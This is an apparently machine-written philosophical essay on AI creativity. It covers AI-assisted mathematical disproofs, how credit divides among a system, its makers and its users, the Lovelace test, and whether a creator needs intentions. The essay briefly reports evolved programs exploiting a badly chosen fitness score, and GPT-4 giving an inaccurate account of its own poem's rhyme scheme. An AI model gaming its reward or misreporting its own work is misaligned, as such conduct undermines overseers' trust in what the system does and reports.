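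But hindsight makes the method look easier than it was. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another number system and take larger and larger regions in it. This gives essentially the same bound whichever system you choose, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman adds that there are many ways to set up the construction and that it is intimidating even for someone who knows the answer. I think the method deserves a fairly high score for surprise, though not as high as the result.

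Simonton's formula is harder to apply than the three criteria separately, because we have to decide what p means for a model. We might take it to be the chance that a single run produces the idea. OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing. If a model succeeds in nine runs out of ten, then with u = 1 and v = 0 its creativity is only 0.1, while a model that succeeds once in a thousand runs scores 0.999. If creativity is an ability, the more reliable model should score higher. This difficulty does not arise with people, because we can't return a mathematician to the same starting point and count how often the idea occurs to them.

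Simonton could reply that p is about what comes to mind at first. The model's record of its reasoning suggests that p was low in this sense. According to Arul Shankar, the model tried a vast array of ideas, mostly in search of a counterexample, before it reached the crucial one in a passage that begins "Suppose optimistically that". The word "optimistically" suggests that v was low too, because the model did not yet know whether the idea would work. On this reading, the disproof scores high. Even so, whether other mathematicians would have thought of the idea seems a better test of originality than the order in which one model tried things.

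### The Jacobian counterexample

Two months later, an AI system helped refute another famous conjecture in a very different way. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point with n coordinates to another such point using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If it is a nonzero constant, the map can be reversed locally, which means that nearby points never land on the same spot. According to the conjecture, another polynomial map then reverses the whole map.

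On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using the company's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his casual post on X. The counterexample is a map given by three formulas that fit on a few lines. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient reader can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, and others checked it in Lean on the day of the announcement.

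In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why the formulas look like a "massive miracle". They have degree seven, so we would expect their determinant to have degree up to 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must vanish, but a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such an example.

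Tao then shows that a simple idea explains most of the miracle. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics are the product of three linear factors, and any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial. So three different pairs give the same cubic, and the multiplication can't be reversed overall. But if you change a pair only slightly, the roots of its polynomials also move only slightly, and you can still tell which root belongs to which polynomial. Once you fix the scale of the polynomials, you can therefore reverse the multiplication locally. The pairs initially form a space of too many dimensions, but one three-dimensional slice of it is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this last step by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

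The counterexample is clearly new, and it is useful because it settles the conjecture in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote. It is probably more surprising than the unit distance disproof, since it remained mysterious even after people had checked it. The disproof came with an argument that experts could follow, while the counterexample was at first a bare set of formulas. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI did not explain its answer. On the product view, the missing explanation makes the result somewhat less useful but no less creative. On the process view, it leaves open whether the system had anything like Tao's idea or found the formulas another way.

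### What the three-criterion account implies

Both results count as creative under the three criteria alone. They were new to everyone and correct, they settled questions that mathematicians cared about, and they surprised people who knew the field. People could disagree about how original the method of the unit distance disproof was, but neither result could reasonably score close to zero on any of the three criteria.

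Neither result looks like a fluke, as the chipped fan was. A random process could hardly write a long proof in which every step is correct, and Tao's count of the coefficients makes luck a poor explanation for the Jacobian counterexample. This answers the objection about flukes but not the whole process view, since a nonrandom process could still lack other things that creativity might require.

It is harder to say how creative the systems are, because Boden defines creativity as an ability, and we cannot calculate a success rate from two famous successes. Wood points out that the unit distance disproof does not show how often an AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong. Applying Ritchie's criteria would require data on those failures too. Still, Boden's account does not require a system to succeed every time, and we do not expect that of mathematicians either. If we accept her account without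 adding a condition about agency or initiative, we should say that these systems are creative in mathematics, though we cannot yet measure well how creative they are. The same system can score close to zero on another task, such as when it is asked for a metaphor about time and compares time to a river.

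## Deciding who deserves the credit: the system, its makers or its user

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. *Ada Lovelace and first computer program* (2018) quotes her suggestion that the engine "might compose elaborate" music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form it could handle. But she also warned her readers not to exaggerate its powers. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

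Sceptics have used these words to support two claims, which Bozenhard discusses separately in *Criss-Crossing Creativity*. One is that nothing comes out of a computer except what people put in. The other is that the programmer deserves the credit even if something new does come out.

Lovelace probably did not believe the first claim in its plain form. She pointed out in the same notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as we knew which operations to carry out. Later programs have produced things their programmers had not thought of. Bozenhard's example is the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1956. It proved most of the theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and its proof of one of them was more elegant than theirs. The second claim is harder to dismiss, because Newell, Simon and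 Shaw wrote the instructions that led to that proof, even though they did not know the proof themselves.

### Turing's reply

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered several versions of Lovelace's objection. To the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied that people cannot be certain their own original work did not grow from something they were taught. He preferred the version that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he could contradict it from experience. Machines often surprised him, largely because he was hasty in working out what they would do and got it wrong.

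Turing's appeal to surprise is a weak answer to Lovelace. A restaurant bill can surprise you if you added it up carelessly, but that doesn't make the bill original. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar to turn a point about originating something into a point about surprising Turing. Turing expected critics to say that his surprise came from a creative mental act of his own, and replied that finding a person or a book surprising requires the same act. That is true, but it doesn't show that the machine contributed anything.

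A program's output can be unpredictable without being creative. One of Turing's programs took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one, but nobody would call them creative.

Two of Turing's other remarks are better. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. People can know the rules of chess without knowing the best move, and a programmer can write a program without knowing what it will work out. Turing also predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. He therefore found it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, and noted that Lovelace had not used the word "only".

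### AARON and the man who wrote its rules

The programmer's claim to credit is strongest when the programmer has written every rule by hand. Harold Cohen, a painter who had represented Britain at the 1966 Venice Biennale, did this for his drawing program AARON. *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter* (Cohen, 1995) gives a simplified example. If the left wrist is closer to the viewer than the left elbow, the elbow is closer than the shoulder, and the wrist is to the right of the left shoulder and no higher than the right one, then the arm hides the torso and AARON must draw the arm first. Cohen measured the points that define AARON's figures from medical illustrations of the skeleton. He based its colouring on a principle he had taught his students for years, that lightness and darkness matter more than hue.

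Much of what a viewer might admire in AARON's pictures therefore came from what Cohen knew about bodies and paint, but he did not foresee all of it. Around 1980 he watched young children scribble and then draw a line around the scribble, and he gave AARON a similar method of constructing a simple core figure and tracing a path around it. The result, which he called "a veritable free lunch", was shapes that were more complex than he could otherwise have produced without much more work and that looked far more like real things than he had expected.

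According to the Computer History Museum's *Can Computers Create?*, people argued over whether AARON or Cohen was the artist when the Tate showed AARON's work in 1983. *Mind, Machine, and Creativity* (Sundararajan, 2013) reports that the AI researcher Bruce Buchanan considered AARON more creative than most of us would claim to be. But Buchanan also noted that it would never choose to break its rules and carried no experience from one drawing to the next.

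Cohen thought AARON proved that machines could do some things that would require creativity in a person, but not that machines could be creative. He later located the creativity in the dialogue between himself and the program. Most of AARON's many pictures were roughly what he expected, and he looked among the others for hints about how to develop the program next. This suggests that we should distinguish a single drawing from the whole project. AARON arranged each drawing without his help, within a style he had largely specified, but over the decades Cohen decided which surprises were worth pursuing. Right Click Save's *On Creativity in Digital Art* quotes his doubt that enough of the criteria behind such decisions could ever be "internal to a program".

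### Training a network instead of writing its rules

Langland-Hassan argues that the programmer's claim to credit does not extend to neural networks. When a computer merely follows someone's list of if-then instructions, he says, the novelty lies in the list, because its author must already have had all the interesting outputs in mind. Nobody writes such a list for a neural network. A network trained to recognise goats will also recognise them in new pictures if its training pictures are numerous and varied enough, although nobody has told it what makes a goat look like a goat. The rule it uses may be spread over millions of connections, and perhaps nobody can put it into words. He says the same of networks that generate pictures.

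His account of hand-written programs is too simple. Cohen wrote AARON's rules without having its shapes in mind, and the Logic Theorist's programmers did not foresee its elegant proof. But hand-written programs still differ from language models in an important way. When AARON draws arms correctly covering torsos, we can find the rule responsible and the person who wrote it, but when a language model chooses a particular metaphor, we will not find a rule that anyone wrote for that purpose.

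Developers choose the network's design, the training examples and what the training rewards. DeepMind's engineers made winning the aim of AlphaGo's training, but they did not tell it to play move 37. Developers are more responsible for traits they deliberately reward. If they train a chatbot to sound cheerful and its elegies are cheerful too, they are largely responsible for the tone.

### Does it matter that the output is determined?

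A sceptic could accept all this but still object that a network's output depends entirely on its weights (the strengths of its connections), its input and the random numbers used in sampling. If all three stay the same, the model will write the same poem again, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding.

Langland-Hassan replies that most scientific accounts of the mind describe human brains as subject to deterministic laws too, yet we don't conclude that people are never creative. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts such an account. Someone who believes that human free will escapes physical causation could reject the reply, but would have to explain why creativity depends on that freedom.

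Who deserves the credit depends on why the model's weights are as they are. Suppose an engineer writes a sonnet and adjusts a model's weights until it prints that sonnet whenever someone types "autumn". The output follows from the weights and the input, and the engineer is the poet. After ordinary training, a sonnet follows from the weights and the input just as strictly, but nobody chose the weights to produce that sonnet.

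Random sampling does little to change who deserves the credit. A random number may decide whether a line ends in "rust" or "smoke", and nobody deserves credit for the draw. But the trained model made both words likely and thousands of others unlikely. With the same random numbers, an untrained network would produce gibberish.

### Evolved programs that surprised their designers

Evolutionary programs give clearer examples, because their designers have often described what they wanted and what they got. Many of these programs score each candidate with a formula, called a "fitness function", and use the scores to choose which candidates to breed from. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes about unexpected results, chosen from 90 submissions.

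One concerns Karl Sims, who also made the picture-breeding program that Boden discusses. In 1994 he evolved simulated creatures built from blocks, hoping that they would learn to walk or crawl. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during a short simulation. They became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, instead of developing useful legs. Some turned somersaults to keep going. Sims had to change the simulation so that it no longer rewarded falling.

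The falling creatures exploited a badly chosen score, but other results were better than the designers had thought possible. In another of the anecdotes, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they searched for gaits that used each foot to a different extent. They assumed that the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, but the program turned it onto its back and made it walk on its elbows.

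Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising cases and picked the best, so their collection doesn't show how often evolutionary programs produce surprising results. But a few good cases are enough to refute the claim that a program can produce only what its designer had in mind.

Sims did not think of falling over, but that does not mean his program deserves the credit, since perhaps nothing in the program thought of it either. If the programmer does not deserve credit for a particular idea, the credit may go to the system or to nobody. Those who hold that only a responsible agent can earn praise would give it to nobody.

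### Prompters, developers and the authors of the training data

A prompter's share of the credit depends on what they contribute. Asking for "a poem about autumn" supplies only a subject that poets have used for centuries. A prompter who supplies the story, the speaker and the central image, rejects forty drafts and rewrites the ending has done much of a poet's work. Between these cases, the prompter resembles a patron such as Pope Julius II, who commissioned the Sistine Chapel ceiling but gets no credit for how Michelangelo painted it.

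Langland-Hassan describes a case where the prompter did very little. He asked GPT-4 for a good prompt for an image about creativity, imagination and AI, and it suggested a dreamscape in which human creativity intertwines with a network of artificial intelligence. He gave this prompt to the image generator Midjourney. He supplied the theme, GPT-4 the scene, and Midjourney the shapes and colours. He calls the picture a collaboration between the two systems "and, to a lesser extent, me".

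Others regard the generator as a tool, like a camera. A photographer does not design the leaves on a tree but still deserves credit for the picture. The comparison suits a prompter who knows how a system tends to respond and steers it towards an image they have in mind. A single short prompt is less like photography, because a photographer can usually see the scene before pressing the button. Pearson and colleagues say that the outputs of generative AI depart from what both programmers and prompters intend. If so, treating the system as a tool does not explain where the unintended features came from.

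Prompters also choose among a system's outputs, which can be a real contribution. In one case, a researcher picked better research ideas from an AI agent's output than those the agent had ranked highest. But someone who picks the best of a hundred generated poems deserves credit for taste, not for writing the poem.

Developers deserve credit for building the system, which can itself be a creative achievement, but that does not entitle them to credit for everything the system produces. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but as Bozenhard notes, none of the people who made it would have stood a chance against him. If they deserved the credit for each of its moves, a composer's teachers would also deserve the credit for each of the composer's symphonies.

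The people who wrote the training data have the most complicated claim. Together they supplied nearly all the knowledge in a language model, but each person's contribution to a given sentence is usually tiny. Bozenhard compares this with human influence. Picasso studied El Greco, Velázquez and Goya before he transformed painting, and we can admire their influence without crediting them with Cubism. An individual writer's claim becomes strong if the output copies one of their passages or depends on one of their unpublished ideas.

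It may be hard to tell whether an AI system's idea came from someone else. In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász describes how people sometimes forget a conversation and then "independently" rediscover an idea they heard in it. He compares this to a language model that has the conversation in its training data. A scholar can at least try to remember and acknowledge the source, but a model's answer often doesn't show where an idea came from.

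### Who could have specified the creative part?

We can settle many of these claims by asking who could have foreseen or specified the features that make the product creative before it existed. If the prompter asked for the surprising image in a poem, the prompter deserves the credit for that image. If a programmer wrote a rule to produce a certain effect, the credit for that effect goes to the programmer. If nobody could have specified the feature and the system can produce such things repeatedly, the system has the best claim, provided a system can deserve credit at all.

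The question is what people could have foreseen without running the network. With enough time, an engineer could calculate by hand everything it will write, since the weights, the input and the random numbers determine it, but that would amount to running the network on paper. Foreseeing that something good will come out is also not enough. OpenAI's researchers may have hoped that their model would solve one of Erdős's problems, but that is very different from knowing how it would do so.

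Foreseeing a feature isn't enough to earn credit for it, either. A teacher who sets a difficult problem may know the solution in full, but a pupil who finds it unaided still deserves the credit. The teacher has a claim only if the solution somehow reached the pupil, for example through a hint. With AI, we should therefore check whether the person put the feature into the prompt, the rules or the training.

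For the unit distance disproof, this divides the credit fairly clearly. Erdős posed the problem, and OpenAI's staff gave it to the model. Earlier number theorists built the number systems. According to the published account, nobody told the model to use a sequence of ever larger systems to place points in the plane, so the model has the best claim to that step. Will Sawin deserves credit for later calculating the exponent. For the Jacobian counterexample, the formulas alone do not show how much came from Levent Alpöge and how much from Claude Fable 5. To divide the credit, we would need the record of what he asked and what the model answered.

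### The Lovelace test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into a test. They thought that Turing's imitation game rewarded tricks, and wanted a test that a machine could pass only by originating something. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, they say that a system passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output.
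2. The output is not the result of a hardware fluke, and the system can repeat the process that led to it.
3. Its designers, or others with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

The third condition makes some sense for hand-written programs. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a story-writing program called BRUTUS, and because they could explain how it arrived at its stories, they did not credit it with originating them.

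For neural networks, the test's result depends too much on what counts as an explanation. If designers must trace an output through the network step by step, they usually can't, so a model would pass even with a cliché such as comparing time to a river. If a general account is enough, such as "training made these words likely in this context", designers can explain almost any output, so even a brilliant proof would fail.

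The test also makes creativity depend on how much researchers know. If they discovered next year how AlphaGo came to choose move 37, the move would no longer count as creative, although nothing about the move or the program would have changed. Yet a complete neurological account of how Bach wrote a fugue would not show that he was uncreative. It is better to ask whether the designers supplied the creative part than whether they can explain it afterwards. Designers can often tell whether they supplied it by checking the prompt, the code and the training data, without understanding the network in detail.

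### What the courts have decided

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has tried to have his AI systems legally recognized as authors and inventors. He applied for copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named his "Creativity Machine" as its author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that American copyright law requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. He also applied for patents that named another system, DABUS, as the inventor. An American appeals court ruled against him in 2022, and the British Supreme Court in 2023, because the patent laws of both countries require a human inventor.

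These rulings interpret statutes. Copyright, for example, normally lasts for the author's lifetime plus a fixed number of years, which makes little sense for a machine. Thaler lost even though the British judges assumed, without deciding, that DABUS had devised inventions. A system can therefore be creative without being an author or inventor in law. Conversely, copyright protects plenty of human writing that nobody would call creative in the ordinary sense.

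### A proposal for dividing credit in mathematics

Mathematicians have to judge papers by people who may have used AI. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes giving no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, "even if a human happened" to do it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. Guo compares AI to high-speed rail, which carries passengers a long way but leaves them to choose the destination. He also gives credit for taking responsibility for the result.

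He applies the same baseline to every paper, including handmade work, because nobody can reliably tell from the prose whether the author used AI. If only those who admitted using it lost credit, people would have a reason to hide it. He also asks mathematicians to disclose what they used AI for, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof.

The baseline will be difficult to set. A model that has read a published proof may reproduce it easily even if it could not have found it, so a fair comparison needs a model that has not seen the paper or anything based on it. The baseline also changes as models improve, so a lemma that deserved credit in January might deserve none in June.

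That may be acceptable for measuring how much a paper adds to what anyone could now get from a machine, but it would be a poor measure of the author's creativity. Someone who works out an ingenious lemma alone has had an idea that was new to them, even if a model could have supplied it in a minute. Juhász, who welcomes AI discoveries, thinks people can still value a human proof as a human achievement, much as they value handcrafted goods, whereas Guo's proposal could give the same proof no credit.

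## Whether the creator must be an intentional agent

OpenAI's model may have the best claim to credit for the decisive step in the unit distance disproof, but it deserves that credit only if it can be creative. Many philosophers deny that it can, because they accept the intentional agency condition, under which a creator must act on its own intentions. Berys Gaut is the condition's best-known defender. In the usual version, as Pearson and colleagues describe it, the agent must consciously have a goal in mind, want to reach it and act for that reason.

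The requirement that a creator be an intentional agent comes mainly from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that none of the psychologists it cites on the definition of creativity mention agency. One of them, Mark Runco, helped give the standard definition its usual wording. Yet in 2023 he argued that AI achieves only "pseudo-creativity" and that it makes no sense to believe machines have intentions.

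### The argument from accidents and nature

Gaut asks you to imagine walking through a studio and knocking over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original painting. He says you would be lucky but not creative. He also denies that an oyster is creative when it makes a new pearl, or a tree when it grows an elegant canopy of leaves. Langland-Hassan quotes a similar example, a unique snowflake, from Stokes and Paul's *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*. Their Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds a snowboarder whose tracks, unknown to her, form a pleasing pattern when seen from high above.

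The argument from these cases has five steps:

1. The spilled painting, the pearl, the canopy, the snowflake and the tracks are all new and valuable.
2. None of them is creative.
3. So novelty and value are not enough for creativity.
4. What they all lack is an agent who intended to make them.
5. So nothing is creative unless an agent intended to make it.

Most people would agree that novelty and value are not enough for creativity, although Rudolf Arnheim, who was willing to call trees creative, might not accept all the examples. Adding surprise doesn't help, because a good painting made by a spill would also be surprising.

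It is much harder to show that the spilled paint, the oyster and the snowboarder aren't creative because they lack an intention, since they lack other things too. You couldn't spill the paint again and expect another good painting. The oyster makes pearls dependably but can't make anything else. The snowboarder never saw her pattern, so she could not have improved it. Any of these differences might explain why we don't call the results creative. To show that intention makes the difference, we would need a case where only intention is missing, in which something keeps producing new and valuable results, adapts to different problems and discards its failures, but intends nothing. AI systems may be such a case, but we can't use them to support the argument, because we are still trying to find out whether they are creative.

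Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, has an example that makes the gap clear. She agrees that ChatGPT does not answer a request by accident, but denies that it must therefore answer intentionally. Her houseplants don't grow towards the window by accident, and they don't do it intentionally either. She uses the plants against people who think that AI must have intentions because its results are no accident. But they also show that we can exclude accidents without requiring intentions. We could ask for a process that is not accidental, and the spilled paint would fail that test. (The houseplant still isn't creative, but one good reason is that it does nothing new.)

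Defenders of the condition must also say how specific the creator's intention has to be. Gaut holds that nobody can be creative while knowing in advance exactly what they will make and how. Brainard illustrates this with two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan exactly. The other starts with a vague idea and experiments, making changes to suit her taste, and only she builds creatively. She meant to build a dollhouse, but she could not have intended its best features before she thought of them. The intention can therefore be quite general, though the snowboarder's intention to get down the hill is too general. If a model can have intentions, the intention to find out whether a particular conjecture is true seems specific enough.

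### The argument from praise

Paul and Stokes argue in *Attributing Creativity* that intention should matter because calling people creative praises them, and we should praise people only for things they are responsible for. They test this with the sentence "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it." They think anyone who said this would have misunderstood the word "creative", as would someone who called Einstein's special theory of relativity creative but denied him any credit for it.

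They also consider how we defend such judgments. Suppose Maggie says a Jackson Pollock painting is creative and Phil asks why. She will probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, and what he was trying to express. Finally, they imagine a world whose inhabitants produce useful tools and beautiful objects purely by instinct, as easily as we breathe. They think such a world would not contain "a shred of creativity". They think these arguments together make a strong case, though none is conclusive.

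The conversation about Pollock shows that people care about how a work came about, which counts against a strict product view, but it doesn't show that they care only about intentions. A good explanation of why move 37 was creative would describe how AlphaGo's search led it to a move that human players would almost never make. The instinctive world is hard to judge, because if its inhabitants can respond to entirely new problems with new inventions, it isn't clear what calling this "instinct" rules out.

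The sentence about *Guernica* sounds odd partly because we know that Picasso painted it. Usage is less settled for machines. Helliwell's *Can AI Create with flair?* quotes Lee Sedol, who had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw move 37 and then said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." He may have been wrong about AlphaGo, but he doesn't seem to have misunderstood the word "creative".

"Praise" can also mean either approval, as when we praise a watch for being accurate, or credit that someone deserves, as when we praise a firefighter for being brave. The argument works only if calling something creative always gives it credit. Pearson and colleagues think it sometimes expresses only approval. On their account, we approve of a system's creativity because it tends to give us new and valuable things, and when the creator is a person we usually also give them credit. They admit an exception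 for harmful creativity. For example, someone may call a fraud creative but wish that the swindler had been less so.

### Who is responsible for a sonnet about cheese?

In May 2023 Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese. The poem moved from "cheddar's sharpness" to "brie's tender heart" and ended with praise of cheese "forever in our hearts". She found it funny and impressive despite some faults in its form. But she did not think that she, the engineers, the people who helped train the model or the poets in its training data were responsible for the poem, which left ChatGPT as the only remaining candidate.

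She tries two accounts of responsibility. The weaker comes from the philosopher Gary Watson, who says that an action is attributable to someone if it shows what they stand for. For example, a scientist's bold hypothesis shows her commitment to understanding nature. If the hypothesis is shoddy, we can criticise her as a scientist without blaming her as we would blame a thief. ChatGPT adopted Brainard's goal in the sense that it carried out her request, and we can say how well it did so. But she thinks it highly implausible that the sonnet, which praises cheese, reveals any values or commitments of ChatGPT's own, such as an appreciation of cheese.

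On Susan Wolf's stronger account, people are deeply responsible for their achievements only if they can perceive, understand and appreciate the world as well as we can. Suppose we learned that El Greco painted elongated figures because an eye condition kept him from seeing that they were elongated. He would still have painted them intentionally, but Wolf thinks we should not judge him by what we see in the pictures if he could not see it himself. ChatGPT can't taste or enjoy cheese, so on her account we should not judge its sonnet as we would judge one by a person who can.

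Brainard's use of Watson is too demanding if it requires a poem to show an attachment to its subject. A poet who dislikes cheese may write a splendid sonnet praising it for a dairy's advertising campaign, and we would not call the poet uncreative. Brainard could answer that the sonnet still shows what the poet cares about as a writer, such as wit or a well-turned line. We would then need to know whether a model cares about anything at all, which we can't learn from a sonnet it writes.

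Even if Wolf's account is right, what a model lacks may matter less for mathematics than for poetry. Much of what we enjoy in a poem about cheese depends on knowing how cheese tastes. Someone who could never taste anything might still be funny about cheese, but would miss part of what the poem means to us. In a mathematical proof, we mainly want to see that each step follows and that the method is a good one. Perhaps that takes real understanding too, but it doesn't require a sense of taste.

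### What reasoning models have changed

Brainard limited her conclusions to the language models publicly available in the summer of 2023. One of her reasons was a report by Microsoft researchers that GPT-4 lacked an "inner dialogue". It had nothing like a scratchpad for the intermediate steps of an argument, and it did not go back and criticise its answer unless the user told it to. Brainard contrasted this with Monroe Beardsley's description of an artist, who compares each new idea with what is already in the work and then keeps or rejects it. As long as models could not do this, she found it hard to see how their process could be intentional in the way human creativity is.

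Reasoning models do have a scratchpad, and they use it to abandon lines of thought that fail and return to earlier ones, usually without prompting from the user. OpenAI's model tried a great many ideas before it reached the one that led to the unit distance disproof. If critical reflection matters because it lets the creator throw out bad ideas and build on good ones, the old objection no longer applies to these systems.

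The objection still applies if the reflection has to be conscious, because written steps don't show that the model experiences anything. A scratchpad also doesn't meet Watson's or Wolf's demands. A model may reject a line about brie for having an extra syllable, but it still doesn't know what brie tastes like.

A model's description of its own work may also be wrong. The philosopher Amy Kind has suggested that we can be more confident that machines are creative once they can explain how they arrived at their results. Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written for him, and it listed many artistic decisions, including an ABAB rhyme scheme in every stanza, but the poem rhymed AABB. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, and it gave this explanation after writing the poem. A reasoning model writes down steps before its answer, and these help to produce the answer, but they could still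 leave out much of what happens in the network. People's explanations of their own ideas are not always reliable either.

### Flair, and skill without understanding

Gaut's agency requirement is that the maker work with "flair", which has four parts, each of which excludes a kind of process that he considers uncreative. Helliwell argues that AI can have something very close to flair.

| What Gaut excludes | What flair requires | Why Helliwell thinks AI can have it |
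|---|---|---|
| Spilling paint by accident | A relevant purpose | Chance plays a part, but training shapes the result |
| Mechanically trying every combination | Some understanding or skill | Systems learn to make good images, which most algorithms can't do |
| Painting by numbers | Judgment in applying rules | A trained network finds its own rules |
| A chimpanzee that goes on painting until the trainer takes the picture away | An ability to evaluate the work | Some systems contain a second network that scores the images |

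The exclusion of mechanical search was partly aimed at computers. Gaut called Deep Blue's method "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess", because it surveyed far more positions than any human could and picked the best. Helliwell suspects that Gaut would also want to exclude AlphaGo, but AlphaGo's search was selective. Image generators don't work through a list of possible pictures.

Understanding is the main obstacle. Gaut doubted that computers could be creative because he took seriously John Searle's argument that they cannot understand anything. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese symbols. By following the book, the man writes sensible answers to questions in Chinese without understanding either. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely because it runs the right program.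 A common reply is that the man and the book together might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Philosophers still disagree about this.

Helliwell tries to avoid the dispute by requiring skill instead of understanding. Gaut once objected that a discovery showed "no understanding or skill", which suggests that either would be enough. Gaut describes a skill as an accomplishment that not everyone shares and that people can learn and practise, and Helliwell thinks AI systems meet this description. She also argues that skill does not require understanding, since a great actor may be unable to explain how acting works and a great athlete may make a poor coach.

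These examples don't quite support her point, because they show only that people can have a skill without being able to explain it. A striker who can't coach still knows what a goal is and why the team wants one. Helliwell also concedes that we could call an AI system accomplished only if we could hold it responsible for its work to some degree, which brings back the problem she hoped to leave out. In her example of evaluation, the second network scores images during training, but developers normally remove it afterwards, so the finished generator doesn't judge the picture it is making. A reasoning model that checks and corrects a proof as it goes is a better example.

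Helliwell thinks AI systems can work purposively and with a kind of flair even though they have no intentions, and she does not conclude that they are agents. If she is right, someone could accept nearly everything Gaut wanted from a creative process and still reject the condition that the creator must be an intentional agent.

### Boden on "real" creativity

Boden's three criteria do not mention agency, but she did not think that meeting them settled whether a computer was really creative. Pearson and colleagues report that in a 2014 chapter she described the creativity of AI as "apparent". According to Langland-Hassan, she suggested in the same chapter that creativity requires autonomy and thought it unclear whether AI had any.

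Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, she held that people use "creativity" in many overlapping and competing ways, so she did not claim to have found its one true meaning. She chose a working definition that excluded AI. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that in 2018 she was willing to call natural processes such as evolution creative. That is hard to reconcile with her doubts about computers, unless evolution is autonomous in a way that computers are not.

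Pearson and colleagues object that the intentional agency condition makes creativity "markedly anthropocentric". Those who defined creativity were mostly interested in human beings, which helps explain why nothing else fits their definitions. Helliwell mentions that the philosopher Caterina Moruzzi makes the same complaint about flair.

A human-centred concept is not necessarily mistaken. If people had defined flying as what birds do with their wings, they would have been wrong to deny that aeroplanes fly. But a parrot that says "I promise" has not made a promise, and it isn't prejudiced to say so. Critics of the requirement that a creator be an intentional agent need to show that creativity is more like flying than like promising. That seems plausible if we care mainly about the results, but less so if we want to know what a work expresses.

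### Evolution and songwriters

Evolution is a candidate for a creator without intentions. It has produced wings and eyes several times, and we need not suppose that it was trying to. In *Creativity Without Agency*, Currie and Turner (2022) accept that evolution is not an agent but think that it shares many of the features we value in creative agents. Their version of flair, which Helliwell quotes, requires a process to be creative in one of Boden's ways, sensitive to its context, spontaneous and likely to prompt inquiry. Evolution meets these conditions through mutation, birth and death rather than the goals and understanding that people use, and it doesn't deserve praise as they do. Currie and Turner think that we lose little by separating creativity from praise.

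Gaut, Paul and Stokes can refuse to call evolution creative, as they do with trees and sunsets. Brainard accepts that, in one ordinary sense, anything that produces new and valuable things is creative, and she thinks AI clearly is creative in this sense. But she is interested in the creativity we prize as one of humanity's most distinctive abilities. To persuade her, Currie and Turner would have to show that evolution has that kind of creativity, which is harder because they separate creativity from praise.

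Artists are harder for defenders of the condition to dismiss. Langland-Hassan quotes several who say their best work doesn't come from conscious intentions. The songwriter Paul Simon said he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say, because whatever he makes up deliberately is predictable. Neil Young said he stops writing as soon as he starts thinking, and starts again when an idea comes "out of nowhere". Brainard quotes Picasso as saying that "to know what you're going to draw, you have to begin drawing." If creativity required having the content of a work consciously in mind before producing it, these artists would hardly count as creative.

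But they did have some intentions when they produced their work. Young sits down to write a song, notices when the writing becomes forced and decides when to stop. Someone who sleepwalks to the piano and plays a new tune does none of this. Artists may also exaggerate how mysterious their work is. Their reports make it implausible that a creator must consciously intend each good idea, but a creator may still have to intend to make something. A defender of the intention requirement can adopt this weaker version, but then has to explain why a model working on a proof does not meet it.

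### From tuning to creative ability

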